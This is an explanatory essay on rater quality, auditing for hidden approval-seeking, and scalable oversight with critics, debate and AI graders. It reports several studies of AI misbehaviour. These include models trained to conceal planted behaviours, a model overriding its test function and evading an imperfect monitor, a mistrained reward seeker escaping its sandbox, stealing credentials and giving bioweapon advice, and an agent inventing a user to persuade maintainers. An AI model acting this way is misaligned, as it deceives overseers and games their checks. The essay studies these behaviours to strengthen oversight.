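In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) audited a model that they had trained to exploit a reward model's known biases. They used invented documents to teach it what reward models supposedly score highly, and Højmark and colleagues note that it then generalised to behave accordingly. This is an extreme case of the problem with cheap feedback, because the model could learn the evaluator's weaknesses by reading about them instead of finding each one by trial and error.

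Testing a method on one model with a planted behaviour cannot show how often the method succeeds. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and deferring to users. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it, and all were further trained not to admit it. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model, making 16 attempts with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per attempt, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

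| What the investigator could use | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Answers with the opening words already supplied, in bulk | 51.6% |
| Messages that the model wrote in the role of the user, in bulk | 53.2% |
| Continuations of plain text outside any conversation, in bulk | 58.0% |
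| Replies after steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The investigator could hold ordinary conversations with the model in every case. The three most successful tools get the model to write something other than a normal reply, since it may have learned to conceal its behaviour only when it answers as an assistant. These tools did better than conversation only when a second AI model generated many varied prompts for them. Tools that read internal activity helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit.

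Flattery was easy to find because it appeared in ordinary replies. Deference to users was much harder to find. The investigator identified it in 17 of 64 attempts with conversation alone and in 41 of 64 with Petri's summaries, although the summaries made the investigator worse overall. One reason may be that a model has to face disagreement before it can defer, and Petri's longer conversations contain more disagreement. An audit for approval-seeking should therefore include users who push back.

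The rules were fairly generous, since an investigator allowed ten guesses might name a common fault such as flattery without having found any evidence for it. A fair comparison would also include models with no planted faults, to see how often the investigator reports a fault in them.

How a model acquired its behaviour strongly affected how easily auditors could detect it. Having the model continue plain text succeeded in over 80% of attempts on models that had learned from documents. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and most of that help disappeared with the stronger training against confession. A model that comes to please its raters through ordinary training has learned from rewarded answers, not from documents about itself, so it may well resemble the harder group. If an auditor finds nothing in such a model, that is only weak evidence that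 it doesn't seek approval, because even the best tool failed in 42% of attempts to find a behaviour known to be present.

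## How can a fixed budget buy better ratings?

Auditors often fail to find approval-seeking in a finished model, so it makes sense to prevent some of it by buying better ratings. On a fixed budget, a developer's basic choice is between many quick ratings and fewer careful ones.

Suppose a developer wants to estimate what share of a model's answers are correct. The usual measure of how far off the estimate will be is its mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth:

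mean squared error = bias² + variance / n

Bias is the average error of the ratings, and variance measures how much individual ratings scatter. Collecting more ratings reduces the error that scatter causes in their average, but it does not reduce bias.

### Many quick ratings or a few careful ones

Suppose rating costs $1 a minute and the budget is $10,000, which buys 10,000 one-minute ratings or 1,000 ten-minute ratings. The other numbers here are invented. Quick raters overstate the share of correct answers by 0.10, and careful raters by 0.02. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 for both groups, which is about right for yes-or-no verdicts that split fairly evenly.

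Quick ratings: 0.10² + 0.25 / 10,000 ≈ 0.0100

Careful ratings: 0.02² + 0.25 / 1,000 ≈ 0.0007

We take square roots to get the typical error, which is 10 percentage points for the quick estimate and about 2.5 for the careful one. Nearly all of the quick estimate's error is bias.

Quick ratings are the better purchase when the budget is below about $234, because it buys so few careful ratings that their random error outweighs the quick ratings' bias. With $10,000 to spend, quick ratings are still better if their bias is below 0.025, as it might be on questions with obvious answers. And if a developer only wants to know which of two models is better, a bias that affects both equally cancels out. Equal bias is risky to assume when comparing a model before and after training, because training can make wrong answers more convincing.

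### Using careful ratings to correct quick ones

A developer can also combine the two by having careful raters repeat a random sample of the quick ratings:

estimate = average quick rating + average of (careful rating − quick rating) on the repeated items

If quick raters approve 60% of all answers, and careful raters approve 8 percentage points fewer than quick raters do on the repeated items, the corrected estimate is 52%. Machine-learning researchers call this method prediction-powered inference. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) points out that it is the difference estimator survey statisticians described in 1976.

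The saving depends on how often quick and careful raters disagree. If they disagree on 10% of items and their average ratings differ by 0.08, the difference between their ratings has a variance of 0.10 − 0.08² = 0.094, much less than the 0.25 variance of a single rating.

| What the developer buys for $10,000 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 10,000 quick ratings | 0.0100 |
| 1,000 careful ratings | 0.00065 |
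| 600 items rated both ways and 3,400 quick ratings | 0.00063 |
| 1,000 careful ratings, with unlimited free quick ratings | 0.00049 |

When the developer pays people for both kinds of rating, the mixed design barely beats careful ratings alone. If the raters disagreed on 20% of items, it would do worse, with an error of 0.0008. The mixed design helps much more when the quick ratings cost almost nothing, as AI labels do. With only $1,000 for careful ratings, adding free quick ratings would cut the error from 0.0029 to 0.0013. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) adds a weight that reduces the influence of the cheap ratings when they are uninformative. With a well-chosen weight, the estimate varies no more than an estimate from the same careful ratings alone.

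The method requires that the carefully rated items also get quick ratings, made under the same conditions as the rest. These items must be a random sample of the whole. A developer who sends only the hard cases to careful raters will measure the bias on hard cases and wrongly subtract it everywhere. If an AI model supplies the quick ratings, the developer should not train it on the careful ratings that will later measure its bias, because it would look more accurate on those items than it is elsewhere. The method does not remove the careful raters' own bias, which is 0.02 in this example.

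To train a model this way, a developer applies the same correction to the penalty that training minimises. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) calculate the penalty with AI labels on a large set of comparisons. They then use a smaller set with human labels to estimate how much the AI labels distort the penalty, and subtract that amount. If different models wrote the answers in the two sets, they reweight the human-labelled comparisons to match the large set. They warn that simply adding some human labels to many AI labels does not generally remove the bias. In the example above, pooling 100 careful ratings with 10,000 quick ones would reduce the bias only from 0.10 to 0.099.

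With very few careful ratings, the estimated correction is itself unreliable. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore remove only part of the bias. They show that, with unlimited cheap labels, the best share to remove is:

share = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the bias of the cheap labels relative to the careful ones, n is the number of careful labels, and S is the variance in the careful labels that the cheap ones cannot predict. In the example, B is 0.08 and S is about 0.085. With ten careful labels, the best share of the bias to remove is 43%, which gives an error of 0.0036 relative to the careful raters' standard, compared with 0.0085 for removing all of the bias and 0.0064 for ignoring it. With 1,000 careful labels, the best share is 99%.

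Leaving some bias in place is riskier in training than this calculation suggests. Mean squared error gives a small bias the same weight as a random error of the same size, but strong optimisation amplifies a bias that points the same way on every prompt.

Bad ratings have four causes: too little effort, too little knowledge, too little information, and a real preference for the pleasing answer. The mixed design can correct errors from any of these, but only if the careful ratings don't contain the same errors. Giving raters ten minutes instead of one mainly addresses a lack of effort, so the careful raters may also need more expertise or information than the quick ones.

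### Test items and bonuses

Raters who are paid to work carefully for ten minutes may not do so. Developers commonly check by hiding golden questions, whose answers they already know, among the ordinary items and paying a bonus to raters who answer them correctly. This encourages effort and may also identify raters who lack knowledge, but it does not teach them what they need to know.

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyse this as a game in which the rater wants the bonus for as little work as possible. A longer test measures effort more precisely, so a rater who is well above the pass mark can do less work with little risk of losing the bonus. As the number of test items grows, effort therefore settles close to the pass mark, and the developer gets roughly the standard it sets.

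The team also ran an experiment with 90 people on the recruitment platform Prolific. Each person made nine comparisons, choosing the safer of two answers, and could earn a bonus of half the base pay by getting both golden questions right. The golden questions looked like all the others for half of the participants, but contained an instruction to pick a particular answer for the rest.

| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven items, for people who passed | For people who failed |
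|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Openly marked | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated good raters from bad ones slightly better, but the gaps are small. With seven items each, 11 points is less than one item per person. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment shows that golden questions help identify careful raters, but it doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful. All the items had fairly clear answers, and hurried rating probably does more harm when the answers are less clear.

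Raters who learn to recognise the golden questions can earn the bonus by answering those carefully and rushing the rest. Liu and colleagues accept that this happens when golden questions are scarce, and recommend using a few dozen to a hundred that look like ordinary items. Raters who cannot tell which items count have to take care over all of them. Using more golden questions also makes it harder to pass by guessing. Someone who tosses a coin gets two out of two right 25% of the time, but at least eight out of ten right only 5% of the time. A rater who is 95% accurate would pass that second test 99% of the time.

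This reply deals with raters who recognise the test, but not with raters who use shortcuts on every item. The team picks golden questions from pairs on which a reward model is most certain, so that the answers are beyond dispute. If that reward model has learned to favour length or confidence, the longer or more confident answer will be the official one in many of those pairs, and a rater who uses the same shortcut will earn the bonus. Developers could guard against this by including items where the shortcut fails, such as a confident answer with an error that an expert has confirmed.

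Many preference questions have no certain answer, so a developer may want an expert to check ordinary ratings instead. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, calculates how many ratings the expert would have to inspect to tell a careful rater from one who sometimes guesses. On three of four datasets, the number was roughly 100 to 500 per rater, because so many pairs of responses were hard to choose between. A company that could afford that much checking might as well hire the experts to do the rating.

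Their alternative is to show raters some items twice and count how often they give the same answer. Suppose careful ratings match 95% of the time and guesses match half the time. Someone who guesses on a fifth of the items should give the same answer on 86% of the repeats. But a rater who always picks the longer answer would match every time, so this test detects guessing but not shortcuts.

The same analysis compares a pass-or-fail bonus with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. In theory, checking four times as many items cuts the developer's loss from imperfect monitoring to about a quarter under steadily rising pay, but only to a little under half under the bonus. According to the golden-question paper, the bonus has the advantage of giving the developer more direct control over the standard that raters meet.

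### Splitting answers into claims

Developers can also make careful reading easier. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a rating screen that shows each answer as a set of short claims, which GPT-4 extracts. The screen fades claims that have little to do with the question and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. Raters can still read the original text.

In a test, 160 people each made five comparisons with this screen and five with an ordinary one. They chose correctly 66.3% of the time with the new screen and 61.6% with the ordinary one, and each comparison took an average of 18 seconds longer with the new screen. Among the 138 people who were less than fully certain of their answers, the gain was 6.4 points.

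For comparison, a majority vote among three people who used the ordinary screen would be right at most 67% of the time, assuming independent errors and equally hard items. Eighteen extra seconds from one rater may therefore improve accuracy about as much as hiring two more raters, which makes the extra time good value at any plausible rate of pay.

However, "correct" in this study means the participant chose the same answer as the original crowdworkers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The screen may have helped people find the better answer or notice what crowdworkers usually like. The researchers also removed questions that needed special knowledge, and they removed pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, so the test provides little evidence about the length shortcut.

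The screen mainly addresses raters' lack of effort, by making good comparisons easier. It doesn't show raters whether a claim is true. Shi and colleagues say it is unsuitable for judging tone or coherence, and acknowledge that the AI model that prepares the claims could add its own bias. In a follow-up with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full screen, 65.7% without the lines and about 63% without the fading. Each version was tested on 108 comparisons, so the differences are only one to four comparisons and don't show which feature helps.

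### Sending people only the doubtful cases

If an AI model labels the easy comparisons correctly, a developer can save its human raters for the rest. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first have GPT-4o label every pair of responses, then train a reward model on those labels. The labels most likely to be wrong are those the reward model contradicts and those for pairs it scores almost equally. The method reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly and sends the next most doubtful pairs to people. It then trains a new reward model, giving the human labels four times their normal weight and leaving out many of the remaining doubtful pairs. It repeats this process several times.

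The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF and on the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected:

| | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with human labels | 6% | 7% |
| Reward model's accuracy with AI labels only | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy after targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |

Using the same number of human labels on random pairs helped far less. Language models trained on the targeted data did slightly better than models trained on only human labels. On HH-RLHF, an AI judge preferred them to a common opponent in 58.1% of comparisons, compared with 55.7% for the models trained on only human labels.

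These results overstate how much human work the method would save, because nobody rated anything for the experiment. Whenever the method required a human label, the researchers looked it up in the existing dataset, which they had already edited. They had trained a reward model on the original human choices and reversed every choice it disagreed with, 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in the summaries. They then treated the edited labels as correct throughout. Their reason was that the original data contained many mistakes, and models trained on the edited labels did perform better. But the method uses a reward model to find mistakes, and the labels it was meant to reproduce had been edited using another reward model.

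Real raters would also find the doubtful pairs harder than average. If each took five times as long as an ordinary pair, labelling 6% of the pairs would still take only 30% of the original time.

Targeting frees money that a developer can spend on longer ratings, experts or better information for the pairs that remain, but it doesn't directly address any of the four causes. It also cannot find consistent errors in the AI labels. If GPT-4o always favours the more flattering answer, a reward model trained on its labels will too, and those pairs will never reach a person.

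### Learning how unreliable each rating is

A developer who already has a large set of noisy ratings can use a few clean ones to estimate which are likely to be wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, do this for ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They give each answer two estimated error rates: μ, the chance that raters reject it if it is good, and ν, the chance that they approve it if it is bad. If r is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, the corrected rating is:

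(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose raters reject 10% of good answers (μ = 0.1) and approve 30% of bad ones (ν = 0.3). An approval then counts as 1.17 and a rejection as −0.5. A good answer's corrected rating averages 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and a bad answer's averages 0. The bias therefore disappears on average, provided the error rates are right. The method estimates these rates by adjusting them until the corrected ratings resemble the clean ratings of similar answers. It then corrects the reward model's training penalty in the same way.

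The researchers kept 5% of the training data clean in each of three datasets and corrupted the rest. They used R² to measure how well the resulting reward models predicted clean labels. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

| Dataset | No correction | Best rival method | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
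| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

Much of the gain came from estimating error rates separately for each answer. With one error rate for the whole dataset, R² on HelpSteer was only 0.100. Language models trained with the corrected reward also scored higher on safety tests.

The main weakness is that the researchers created the errors themselves, flipping labels with probabilities based on another reward model's scores. Real raters may make errors that are harder to predict from the text. The correction also becomes unstable on the answers that mislead people most. If raters approve a bad but convincing answer 90% of the time, and would reject a good one like it 5% of the time, the formula divides by 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05, and a single rejection counts as −18. If the two error rates, μ and ν, add up to more than 1, the method's guarantee no longer holds.

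Like the mixed design, CleanRM can correct errors whatever their cause, as long as the clean ratings are free of them. Its clean set can be small, so a developer could afford to have experts check those answers at length. But if the people who give the clean ratings also prefer to hear that they are right, the method will count that preference as correct. For advice about a quarrel, the developer could instead ask someone who has heard both sides, or ask the user a month later whether the advice helped.

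## Can AI assistance or AI graders replace careful human checking?

Careful ratings can correct hasty ones only if someone can give them. Suppose an AI model writes a program that counts the days between two dates and treats every fourth year as a leap year. A year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 2000 was one and 2100 will not be. The program is right for any two dates between March 1900 and February 2100, but it counts one day too many between a date in January 2100 and one in April 2100.

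A rater who has never heard of the century rule could test this program for an hour, using dates from their own lifetime, and see only right answers. More time or higher pay wouldn't help, because the rater is already trying and has no reason to think of the year 2100. The developer can look for somebody who knows the rule, but such people become scarcer and more expensive as models are used for harder work, and for some tasks there may be nobody who knows enough.

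Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise work they could not reliably judge alone, usually by using another AI model. Most of these methods rely on faults being easier to recognise than to find. For example, once somebody suggests trying April 2100, the rater can check the result against a calendar in a minute.

### Three kinds of help with one program

A critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's work. Here it might report that the program counts a 29 February in 2100, and the rater could confirm this and reject the program. But critics also report faults that don't exist. Given a corrected version of the program, a critic might wrongly flag it for counting a 29 February in 2000, on the grounds that years ending in 00 are not leap years. This explanation sounds knowledgeable, and a rater who doesn't look it up will reject a program that works.

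In a debate, one model argues that the program is correct and another argues that it is not. The second model points to 2100, the first replies that 2100 is divisible by four, and the second cites the century rule. The rater then only has to find out how many days February 2100 has. The first model can also answer a mistaken objection about 2000, which gives some protection against false alarms. Debate fails if neither model knows the rule, or if the rater sides with whichever model argues better.

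The developer can also split the task into parts and have people check separately how the program reads dates, how many days it assigns to each month, which years it treats as leap years and how it adds up the total. Someone checking only the leap-year rule will probably look it up. However, the program can still give wrong answers when each part looks right on its own, for instance if two parts both count the first day.

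### Early experiments with critics and debate

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found faults they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had deliberately added to mislead them. The researchers also saw signs that even large models could detect problems that their critiques left out, so a model may have detected a fault even when its critique reports none.

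OpenAI then tried critics on computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that people preferred the critics' comments to human reviewers' in 63% of cases, and that the critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless", although most of that data was not code. This is unusually direct evidence of missed errors in a released product's training data.

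The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone but reported fewer false ones, so they mainly helped by rejecting false alarms. OpenAI trained the critics on human ratings too, so a critic can learn to write comments that look thorough. The 63% figure is also based on which comments people preferred.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate with judges who could not read the story they were asked about. Two models that had the text argued for different answers. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, whereas Wen and colleagues found that a single model trained to win approval misled its evaluators more often. The presence of an opposing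 debater may explain the difference, although the experiments also differed in other ways. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

### What false alarms cost

An example with invented numbers shows when a critic is worth using. Suppose a rater working alone catches a quarter of faulty programs and wrongly rejects one sound program in 30. A critic finds the fault in 80% of faulty programs but also reports a fault in 25% of sound ones. The rater can believe every report or check each one. When checking, the rater judges correctly nine times out of ten. The table gives the number of wrong verdicts per 100 programs.

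| | 40 programs are faulty | 5 programs are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 32 | 7 |
| Rater believes every report | 23 | 25 |
| Rater checks every report | 13 | 4 |

Even a rater who believes everything the critic reports does better with the critic than without it when faults are common, but does far worse when faults are rare, because nearly all the reports are then false alarms. Models make fewer mistakes as they improve, so relying too heavily on a critic with a fixed rate of false alarms becomes more harmful.

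### Human raters with AI help

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured over-reliance in a realistic rating task. People recruited online judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and the researchers compared these verdicts with those of more careful human raters. An AI model did the same task by searching the web for evidence, judging each sentence up to 50 times. The researchers took the majority verdict and used the share of runs that agreed with it as a measure of confidence.

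The AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual people 75.1%, and a majority vote among several people 80.6%. But on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using the majority vote for just those sentences raises overall accuracy by (280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points, to 89.3%. This resembles the method of sending people only the doubtful pairs, but has the advantage that real people did the rating.

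The researchers then gave separate groups different parts of the AI's work to help them with the doubtful sentences:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, the AI's reasoning and its verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
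| Opposing arguments for both verdicts | About the same as with no help | About the same as with no help |

Raters who saw everything tended to go along with the AI, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate than raters with no help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Showing raters only the evidence avoided this deference and raised accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%.

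The opposing arguments neither helped nor misled the raters, who may have ignored them. This was a weak test of debate because neither side could answer the other and the raters could search the web themselves.

In a further round, the researchers collected enough ratings to take a majority vote among people who saw the evidence. Those votes were right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which brought the combined accuracy of people and AI to 91.3%. The combination made 29% fewer mistakes than the AI alone.

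When the same pool of raters was tested again after more practice, showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate. The accuracy of individuals working without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, though some of this could reflect which people kept taking part. Dividing the work between people and AI still produced better results than either alone. A developer who introduces an assistant therefore needs to keep testing whether it helps, and may find that giving raters more practice helps more.

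The experiment also can't show how people would supervise work beyond any human's ability, because other people supplied the correct labels. Checking a sentence on the web is hard for someone in a hurry, but it is still possible.

### AI feedback and rubrics

If the AI is more accurate than most raters, a developer may prefer to replace them. Training on AI feedback uses a model to compare answers, often with the help of written principles, and its best-known example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022. The method is fast and cheap, but AI judges take shortcuts too. They often prefer longer answers, different judges make some of the same errors, and most of the judges Wu tested changed their verdicts when somebody disagreed.

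Jain and colleagues point out that developers still use human judgments to train and evaluate AI raters. Because this set of judgments is smaller, checking it carefully is more affordable. It is also more important, because any shortcut in it can affect every verdict the AI rater gives.

The commentator Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is an impression from using the model, not a measurement, and OpenAI's training may not be the reason.

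A rubric makes the standard explicit. For the program that counts days, it might give one point each for ten things, including clear names, helpful comments, sensible error messages and correct results. The faulty program could score nine, while a correct but untidy one scores seven. The developer can fix this by requiring correct results before awarding any other points. Such a mistake is easier to notice and fix in a written list than in a rater's general impression. But the AI grader still has to decide whether the results are correct, and a grader that doesn't check the century rule will give the faulty program that point too.

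### Automatic tests

Tone and length don't affect the result of an automatic test, but the test covers only the inputs that somebody chose. The faulty program would pass a hundred tests that used dates between 1950 and 2050. A model may also be able to interfere with the test.

*Steering RL Training* describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, learning to game its reward. Researchers rewarded the model for solving programming problems and checked its solutions with a function called run_tests(). They deliberately left a loophole that a developer could easily create by accident. If the model's answer defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the loophole.

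Before training, the model used or tried to use the loophole 0.09% of the time. In every run, it discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. Afterwards, 79% of its answers failed the real tests but passed tests it had written for itself, some of which checked nothing. Another 14% were correct but replaced the tests anyway.

The researchers tried penalising answers that a monitor identified as cheating. This worked with a perfect monitor, and the model became slightly better at programming than one trained without the loophole. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, the model still learned to cheat in one of three runs.

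On problems the model couldn't solve, cheating still scored higher on average than answering honestly. An answer earned 0.5 for using the right format and 3 for passing the tests, and the penalty for getting caught cheating was also 3. A cheating answer therefore earned 0.5 if it was caught and 3.5 if it escaped. If one in ten escaped, cheating earned an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, compared with 0.5 for an honest answer that failed. At that rate, a penalty above about 3.33 would have removed the advantage, but the monitor also wrongly accused some honest answers, and a larger penalty would have punished those more.

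Claude Haiku 4.5, the AI judge used as the monitor, identified cheating with 67% accuracy before training but only about 50% during it. It still caught most of the cheating, so the penalty gave some protection, but the penalty also fell on many honest answers and made the model worse at programming. The judge was less accurate on long answers, and in one run the model's answers grew unusually long while cheating went undetected. The researchers are cautious about this single run, but it looks much like a model exploiting a hurried rater's trouble with long text.

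### What learning to cheat can lead to

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that learning to cheat in coding environments could lead a model to misbehave in other settings. According to *Steering RL Training*, Anthropic found that penalising the cheating with an accurate monitor limited this spread, as did inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. The idea is that a model learns less about disobedience from cheating it is allowed to do. With Qwen3-4B, inoculation prompting protected only inconsistently against the cheating itself.

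In a later Anthropic study, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 real training environments that they knew allowed cheating. They consider this a plausible stand-in for what might happen if a developer made little effort to prevent cheating. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked such a system after describing the system as real. Before this training, the model never launched unauthorised attacks.

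The model also gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. It appeared to behave well when there was no clear grader or when misconduct could not earn a high reward, and the team found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. This pattern makes the misconduct hard to catch with ordinary behavioural tests. The late o3 checkpoints were similarly honest or dishonest depending on what they believed the grader rewarded.

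The team tentatively concludes that cheating in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent real incidents. Its evidence comes from one deliberately mistrained model in simulations, and the team did not test whether careless human ratings would have the same effect.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments with human comparisons, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argued that training on ratings rewards high scores rather than real help, and that models are learning to game the scoring. Christiano gave the example of a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. After posting malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the agent invented a user to persuade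 the people in charge of the project that its request was reasonable.

In an interview published days later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk of a takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. According to Patel's summary, he thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will find the solution themselves.

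These are one well-informed person's forecasts. The experiments on cheating support his claim that training for scores can produce models that pursue scores, but they don't show how likely a takeover is. Cheap feedback is also a problem for his hope, because people would have to recognise a good solution when an AI system offered one, or trust another AI system to recognise it.

### How well do AI models judge research?

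*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good safety research proposals from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The discussions sometimes revealed that one researcher had misread the text. Discussing the scores and keeping only the judgments researchers felt sure of raised estimated agreement from 53% to 68%. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, for which estimated human agreement was 77%.

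The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and this was the best of many models, so the result is barely evidence of skill. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. When two proposals addressed the same question, models also seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it, which is fairly easy to see, and too little to whether the research was worth doing.

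Because the test has so few pairs, its margin of error is about ten points either way, and small differences between models mean little. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had written very little reasoning and could not search the web. Nobody knows which proposals would have led to the best research, so the test measures agreement with fairly quick expert opinion.

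Models do much better at designing experiments when the results can be measured. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) asked models and human experts to choose experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems. A separate AI agent ran the experiments the models chose. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best expert attempts to reach the same score, although the uncertainty was wide (1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient). In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions.

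### Where answers can be checked

The best case for optimism is that AI systems can make rapid progress on safety problems that people know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten such problems, including sycophancy, deception and hiding uncertainty. The agents proposed training methods for small open models, tested them and refined those that raised the scores. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the gains held on tests the agents had not seen and on larger models.

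Nearly all the methods for reducing sycophancy trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For example, a model can answer a question without knowing the user's opinion, then learn to give the same answer when the user states one. This needs no human ratings, so raters who like agreement can't bias it. But it teaches consistency rather than accuracy, so a model whose original answer is wrong will learn to repeat it.

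Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. For deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human ideas. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. The agents' methods may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores for this fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in half of them, and the check for lost abilities was too coarse to reject those methods.

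In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, a problem even closer to cheap feedback. The weaker model stands in for people supervising an AI system that knows more than they do. On one set of chat data, the agents closed 97% of the remaining gap to a model trained on correct labels, for about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. However, the researchers could score the agents' progress against correct labels, which people supervising work beyond their own ability would not have.

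Agents that improve a score can also learn to game it. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two thirds of these, an agent simply reran the same method, hoping for a luckier score, and none of the methods the team reported came from cheating. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, based on three projects at Arcadia Impact, describes more brazen cheating and agents that raised a score while missing the purpose of the task. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-heavy changes, too many for even expert reviewers to check carefully, and researchers who looked through them often came away with the wrong impression.

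*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this could produce false confidence that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. AI agents doing research tend to make the same mistakes when they are built from the same model, and the people checking them share biases too. Suppose any one of five findings would be enough to show that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but 1 in 10 if the errors would all come from one shared assumption.

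Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people then refine the results. An agent cost about $4 an hour in their study, compared with $150 for a human researcher. At those prices, a developer can leave much of the searching to agents and have its experts check whether the tests measure the right thing.
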